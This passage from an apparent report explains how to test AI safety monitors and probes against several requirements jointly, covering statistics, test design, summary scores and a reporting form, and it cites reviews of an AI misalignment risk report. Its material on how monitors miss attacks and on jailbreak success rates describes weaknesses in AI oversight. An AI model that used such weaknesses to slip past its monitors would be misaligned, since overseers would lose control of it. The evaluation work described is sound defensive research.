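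Combining techniques can't supply low compute use or a low false-positive rate in the same way, because every layer that runs on all traffic adds computation, and every layer that can raise a flag may add false alarms. A cascade saves computation but loses the guarantee on detection, because its most compute-intensive classifier reads only part of the traffic. For either design, the operator needs to know the whole system's false-positive rate, delay and compute use at the thresholds that will be used in deployment.

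Techniques that alter the model or its inputs have no such guarantee, because each can undo the effect of another. After unlearning, steering or compression, a developer has to check again whether the removed knowledge is still gone, whether the model refuses requests in subjects the change was not meant to affect, and whether any probe that reads the altered activations is still accurate. The results hold only for the finished model, with the changes made in the order the developer will use.

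## How to test and report several properties together

Once a safeguard is assembled, someone has to test it against all its requirements and report the results so that others can check them. Drug regulators face a similar problem with medicines that are useful only if they do several things at once, and the regulators' methods apply fairly directly to AI safeguards.

### A test for "all of these hold"

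Suppose a monitor must catch at least 90% of harmful conversations, flag at most 0.1% of harmless ones, and respond within half a second at least 95% of the time. Tests on samples give only estimates, so a monitor that falls short of a requirement may still pass by luck.

To limit this risk, the developer tests each requirement separately. Each test starts by assuming that the monitor fails the requirement (the null hypothesis). The monitor passes only if a monitor that fails the requirement would do at least that well at most 5% of the time. The developer accepts the joint claim only if the monitor passes every test. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test.

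The procedure needs no correction for the number of requirements. If the joint claim is false, the monitor falls short of at least one requirement, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement. Having to pass the other tests too cannot raise that chance, so the risk of wrongly accepting the joint claim is at most 5%, regardless of how many requirements there are or how their results are related.

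The US Food and Drug Administration uses the same logic when it judges medicines. Its guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) uses the term "co-primary endpoints" for outcomes that must all improve for a drug to count as effective. For example, a migraine drug trial may have to show that more patients are free of pain after two hours and that more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. The trial needs no correction for multiple testing because the drug must succeed on both endpoints. If success on any one endpoint is enough, a correction is necessary because each endpoint adds a chance of a false success. With ten independent endpoints and a 2.5% chance of a false success on each, the chance of at least one is about 22%.

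The FDA rejects raising the significance level of each co-primary test to make up for the difficulty of passing them all. If a drug affects neither pain nor nausea, its chance of passing two independent tests at the 2.5% level is only 0.06%. Raising the level of each test to 15.8% would bring that chance back to 2.5%, but would protect patients only from drugs that affect neither symptom. A drug that relieves pain very well and has no effect on nausea would almost certainly pass the pain test, and it would then have a 15.8% chance of wrongly passing the nausea test. Such increases would be particularly risky for AI safeguards, which often do well on most requirements and badly on one.

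### The risk of rejecting a good system

Strict joint tests reject more systems that deserve to pass. A test's power is the chance that it recognizes a system that meets the requirement by a stated margin. If the tests are independent, their powers multiply:

| Number of tests | Chance of passing all, with 80% power each | Power each test needs for 80% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 89% |
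| 3 | 51% | 93% |
| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 98% |

If three independent tests each have 80% power, a system that has all three properties has about a 51% chance of passing them all. If the tests are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from 40%, when their failures never overlap, to 80%, when they always coincide. To guarantee an overall chance of at least 80% whatever the dependence, each test must have 93.3% power, slightly more than the 92.8% required when the tests are independent.

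Raising a test's power from 80% to 93% at the 2.5% significance level requires about 50% more cases. For this reason, the FDA advises careful thought before using more than two co-primary endpoints, and a developer should likewise keep the list of strict requirements short.

A system that meets a requirement is most likely to fail the test when it exceeds the requirement only narrowly. To show at the 5% level that a monitor catches at least 90% of harmful conversations, a developer with 100 harmful test conversations needs it to catch at least 96 of them. A monitor with a true catch rate of 94% will do this only 28% of the time. With 400 test conversations, it will pass about 87% of the time.

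The rule of three is a shortcut for bounding the rate of rare errors. If a monitor flags none of n harmless conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. A monitor with a false-positive rate of p flags none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No false alarms in 3,000 harmless conversations therefore supports a rate below about 0.1%. With one false alarm, the developer would need about 4,700 conversations to support the same bound.

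Confirming very low rates requires far more data. The earlier monitor needed a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its flags to be right, and supporting that figure would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no flags. The conversations would also have to be independent samples of real traffic, since 33,000 rewordings of 100 prompts provide much less evidence.

Separate tests don't show how often the properties occur together in individual cases, so an operator who needs prompt warnings should count the harmful conversations that the monitor flags in time. The FDA allows a similar design, in which a patient with type 1 diabetes counts as responding to a cell transplant only if their blood sugar measure returns to normal and they stop having episodes of low blood sugar.

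### Choosing test conditions

A monitor also has to work under different conditions, which may interact. With five changes that can each be present or absent, there are 32 combinations. If testing all of them is too expensive, six tests can cover every pair. For any two changes, at least one test includes both, one includes neither, and one includes each without the other:

| Test | Long input | Another language | New subject | Typing errors | Disguised wording |
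|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 5 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 6 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software engineers call this pairwise coverage. Changing one condition at a time would also take six tests, including one with no changes, but it would miss a weakness like that of the earlier probe, which did badly only on long Ukrainian documents. That probe would probably fail tests 3 and 4.

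Pairwise coverage is good at finding problems, but it often doesn't show what caused them. If the monitor fails only test 4, the cause might be the combination of a long input and a new subject, or all three changes together, and the developer has to run another test to find out. The six tests also cover at most 60 of the 80 possible settings of three changes at a time. Sengupta's experiment with training improvements used 16 of 32 combinations because it was meant to estimate the size of each effect.

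Adding conditions makes it harder for a good system to pass. Three requirements under six conditions make 18 tests, and if the tests are independent, each needs a power of almost 99% to give a good system an 80% chance of passing them all. A developer may therefore prefer to set strict limits for the few conditions that matter most and use the rest to look for large failures.

### One probe under single and combined changes

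In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested a frozen probe under both kinds of change. Their prompts paired eight names with eight obligations, added distracting text, and asked which obligation belonged to one of the names. The model sometimes answered wrongly even though a linear probe could read the correct answer from its activations. The researchers used disagreement between the probe and the model as a warning that the model's answer was wrong.

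They then changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text, or the amount of interference, without retraining the probe. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for the probe-based warning than for the model's own confidence. The last column averages five of the six models tested, excluding OLMoE-1B-7B.

| Change | OLMoE-1B-7B | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.018 | +0.141 |
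| New vocabulary | +0.039 | +0.124 |
| New style of text | +0.032 | +0.119 |
| New amount of interference | +0.085 | +0.086 |
| New vocabulary and style | −0.081 | +0.105 |
| New interference and style | −0.149 | +0.118 |

The probe had an advantage on all six models when each change was made alone, but on only five under each combination. On OLMoE, each change by itself slightly increased the advantage. If these effects had added up, the advantage would have been +0.053 with new vocabulary and style, and +0.099 with new interference and style. Both were negative instead, so testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed the failure.

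Combined changes are not always worse. On each of the other five models, the probe's advantage was larger when both the interference and the style changed than when only the interference did. The OLMoE result is also less certain than it looks, because Ravulapalli and colleagues give no margins of error for individual models in this test and the probe's advantage on OLMoE was small to begin with.

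The study reports no result for new vocabulary combined with new interference. Four tests would have covered every pair of the three changes, with one test for no change and one for each pair. The researchers ran six tests and still missed that pair, so a developer should choose the combinations before testing begins.

### How summaries change the winner

A full table lets readers apply their own requirements, but people comparing many systems usually want something shorter. Five invented monitors show how much the choice of summary matters. Each has a score out of 100 for the share of familiar attacks it catches, the share of unfamiliar attacks it catches, and its efficiency. An efficiency score of 100 means the monitor adds no computation, and 0 means it doubles the computation. The operator requires at least 80 for familiar attacks, 50 for unfamiliar attacks and 75 for efficiency.

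| Monitor | Familiar attacks | Unfamiliar attacks | Affordability | Average | Harmonic mean | Lowest score | Meets every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 95 | 40 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 40 | No |
| B | 90 | 70 | 62 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 62 | No |
| C | 66 | 68 | 66 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66 | No |
| D | 82 | 55 | 78 | 71.7 | 69.4 | 55 | Yes |
| E | 80 | 52 | 70 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 52 | No |

A has the highest equally weighted average, and B has the highest harmonic mean (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals). C has the highest minimum score, but only D meets every requirement. The Pareto frontier includes all four and excludes only E, which is worse than D on every measure, even though E has a higher average than C.

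In a weighted sum, a strength can make up for a serious weakness. This is how a Gemini probe that missed nearly nine in ten long attacks could get a better overall score than a language-model monitor. The FDA warns of a similar problem with composite endpoints, which combine events such as heart attack, stroke and death into one outcome. A drug may improve the combined outcome mainly by preventing the least serious event, and may even make a more serious one more common. Trial reports should therefore also give the results for each component.

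Meeting every requirement is the right test for an operator with firm needs, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far a monitor fell short. The Pareto frontier requires no weights or minimum levels. It can narrow the choice considerably, as when it left two of Anthropic's four systems, but here it leaves four out of five.

The averages and the lowest score also depend on the scales. If a computation score of 0 meant tripling the computation instead of doubling it, A's score would rise from 40 to 70 and its harmonic mean to 85.7, ahead of B's 79.5. D would still be the only monitor to meet every requirement, because the requirement of 75 represents a limit of 25% added computation, which doesn't change with the scale.

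Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, use the harmonic mean to rank safety methods for image generators. They fine-tune each protected generator on harmless pictures, because this routine step can bring back unsafe images. Their score combines safety (S), faithfulness to the prompt (P), image quality (Q) and robustness to the fine-tuning (R), each between 0 and 1:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

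Alam and colleagues chose this formula so that excellent scores cannot make up for a poor one. It limits how much they can do so but does not prevent it. For example, a method with three perfect scores and one of 0.4 gets 0.73, which is higher than the result for a method that scores 0.7 on everything.

The quality score is also a problem because it depends on which methods are compared. The method with the best image quality scores close to 1, the worst scores close to 0, and the others fall in between. If the worst method gets 0.001, the value the paper suggests, its overall score cannot exceed 0.004, even if its images are only slightly worse than the rest.

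Adding a method to the comparison can even reverse the order of two others. In this invented example, method X scores 0.9 on both safety and faithfulness, method Y scores 0.7 on both, and each scores 0.5 on robustness. On the raw quality measure, where lower is better, X has 25, Y has 20 and the worst method has 30. This gives X a quality score of 0.5 and Y nearly 1, so Y leads overall by 0.68 to 0.64. If someone adds a very poor method with a raw quality of 70, X's quality score rises to 0.9 and X leads by 0.75 to 0.68.

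The robustness score also has an odd scale. It is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, so a method that keeps harmfulness unchanged scores only 0.5. These problems don't affect the four underlying measurements, which are still useful if they are reported separately.

### Mapping performance over several resources

A summary describes systems that already exist. Before building one, a developer may want to know which combinations of resources could meet the requirements. Goyal and colleagues offer a way to find out in their study of AI audits, whose findings on lie detection appeared earlier. Their method has seven steps:

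1. Choose what the audit should measure.
2. Choose a measure of the audit's success.
3. Design a probe that performs the audit.
4. Decide which resources to vary and by how much. They varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the probe.
5. Train and test a probe at every combination of these resources.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
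7. Draw curves through the combinations with equal scores, like the contour lines on a map.

If a contour connects a point with much access and little data to one with little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one for the other. The maps differed greatly between tasks. One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough, and greater access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to detect when a developer had reported the model's response to a different input. A probe with access to only the final predictions had an AUROC of about 0.5 however much data it had, so data could not replace access.

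The same method could map several requirements at once. In the lie-detection task with hidden-layer access, AUROC on familiar lies kept rising with more training data, but AUROC on unfamiliar lies held steady up to about 560 examples and then began to fall. Drawing both sets of contours on one map would show whether any amount of data met both requirements. Someone who mapped only familiar lies would conclude that they should collect as much data as possible.

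Each point on such a map shows that some probe reached that score with those resources, and neighbouring points may come from different probes. The published contours also use the best of 64 runs, chosen by score on the test data. If all 64 were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would on average score about 2.3 standard deviations too high. The map can help developers decide what to build, but they still have to freeze one probe and test it on new data.

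### A form for reporting joint evidence

A report of joint evidence can fit on one page. In this invented example, a developer fixes the following details on 4 May, before any testing: version 3 of a probe's weights, reading layer 30 of version 2.1 of the protected model; a threshold of 0.71, set on separate harmless conversations; and 16-bit numbers with batches of up to 32 requests. The developer also writes down every requirement, then fills in the rest of the table:

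| Requirement | Required level | Test data | Result | 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations flagged | At most 0.1% | 10,000 conversations | 0.04% | 0.09% | Met |
| Familiar attacks caught | At least 90% | 400 attacks | 95% | 92.8% | Met |
| Unfamiliar attacks caught | At least 80% | 200 attacks | 83% | 78% | Not shown |
| Attacks in long Ukrainian documents caught | At least 80% | None | – | – | Untested |
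| Added computation | At most 1% | Peak traffic | 0.6% | 0.7% | Met |
| Successful attacks by people who adapt to the probe | At most 2 per 1,000 attempts | Version 2 only | – | – | Untested |

The 95% limit is the worst value that remains plausible given the sample, and the verdict is "met" only if that value satisfies the requirement. The probe caught 83% of unfamiliar attacks, but its true rate could be as low as 78%, which is below the required 80%, so the result is neither a pass nor a proven failure. If the true rate is 83%, the developer would need to test about 1,050 attacks to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 80%.

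The last line counts as untested because people attacked version 2, and version 3 has different weights. The developer can mention the earlier result in a note, with a reason to think it carries over. Version 3 meets three requirements, but the developer cannot yet claim that it meets all the requirements at once.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, proposes a similar table for defences against jailbreaks. Its columns cover harmful replies, usefulness on harmless tasks, excessive refusals, delay or computation, the model's version, whether the attacks adapted to the defence, how many attempts and turns attackers had, and how reliable the judge of the replies was.

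Some of these columns would improve the invented form. The number of attempts matters a lot, because an attack with a 1% chance of success per independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. So does the judge's reliability, because a language model that misreads replies can distort every detection rate. But the proposed columns do not include the defence's weights and threshold, or a level it has to reach. Readers could fill in the whole table and still combine the refusals at one threshold with the attack results at another.

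Ulurmak and Kurban also tried marking weak evidence when they compared ten language models. Their first table marks 13 of its 70 basic scores as estimated. A second table, which shows the source of each score, labels 27 as estimated and five more as mixed. The paper explains that the two kinds of marks are distinct, but someone who saw only the first table would think GPT-5.3's score for resisting 100 attempts was a reported result, when the second table lists it as an estimate. A form needs a single set of labels, placed next to the numbers they describe.

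### Who could require it

Reviewers of research papers can start by checking whether all the figures in the abstract describe the same configuration, which requires no new experiments. With this check, reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 abstract would have found that the red-teaming and the 0.38-point rise in refusals came from different systems.

Benchmark makers have more influence because they decide what researchers submit. They can require one fixed set of weights and settings for all tests, as MUSE in effect did by measuring several requirements on each edited model. They can also publish every component of a combined score. AI companies are often the only ones who can test a safeguard on real traffic, and they choose the configuration that users get.

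Outside assessors can check a company's claims only if the company states them clearly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or refute. She worries that people are discussing auditing before companies make such claims. A form with fixed configurations and required levels would give assessors specific claims to check, at least for individual safeguards.

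Risk from a whole AI system is harder to put in a table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to support its conclusion about the risk from misalignment, in which models pursue harmful aims of their own. Some of the claims back each other up, so a reader can doubt one of them and still accept the conclusion. For example, the report claims that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that if it had, the company would be somewhat likely to limit the harm.

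In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

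A single verdict of "low risk" would not show how much the conclusion depends on the model's limited capabilities. A form with separate lines would mark capability as "met" and alignment and monitoring as "not shown". Readers could then see that the conclusion might not hold for a more capable model, even with the same safeguards. The review is therefore a good argument for reporting each result separately, although Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

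In November, METR published a second review, based on much greater access, of the risk that AI might speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reporting only an overall verdict would have left out the second finding.

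### Objections to joint tests

Joint tests can be expensive, especially if they include weeks of red-teaming. But much of the evidence is cheaper than it appears, because one run on labelled traffic can measure detection, false alarms, delay and computation together. Only techniques that pass these cheaper tests need to be tested by human attackers. The full cost then falls on those who want to deploy a system, who usually have more money than the researchers who invented the technique. Some small organizations still won't be able to afford full testing, and they should report which properties they didn't test.

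Requiring joint evidence could also discourage early research if reviewers treated every untested property as a failure. Drug trials avoid this by separating primary endpoints, which researchers use to judge whether a drug works, from exploratory ones, which may suggest new hypotheses. The FDA does not ask for statistical correction of exploratory endpoints because researchers generally do not use them to support conclusions. Similarly, a paper introducing a new kind of probe could report one promising property and mark the others as untested.

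Minimum levels are partly arbitrary, since a monitor that catches 90% of attacks is hardly safer than one that catches 89.9%. But many can be based on practical limits. If a service handles a million conversations a day, almost all harmless, and reviewers can read 200 alarms a day, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.02%. Combined scores are also partly arbitrary, because their weights and scales are just as open to dispute and harder to see. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that the decision at hand should determine the weights. Publishing the individual measurements lets operators with different needs set their own minimum levels.

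The form's main weakness is that developers can game it. A developer can choose easy test data, set low requirements, or test many configurations and report only the one that passes. The intersection-union test needs no correction for the number of properties, but it does for the number of configurations. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations, each of which falls just short of one requirement and easily meets the rest. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64% if the results are independent. The developer can prevent this by testing the chosen configuration again on new data, or by testing each of the 20 at the 0.25% level.

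Developers may also train on public test data, deliberately or not. Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Keeping the test data secret reduces this problem, but then outsiders cannot check whether the tests are fair. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of questions, which allows comparison over time, with hidden ones that the benchmark makers replace regularly.
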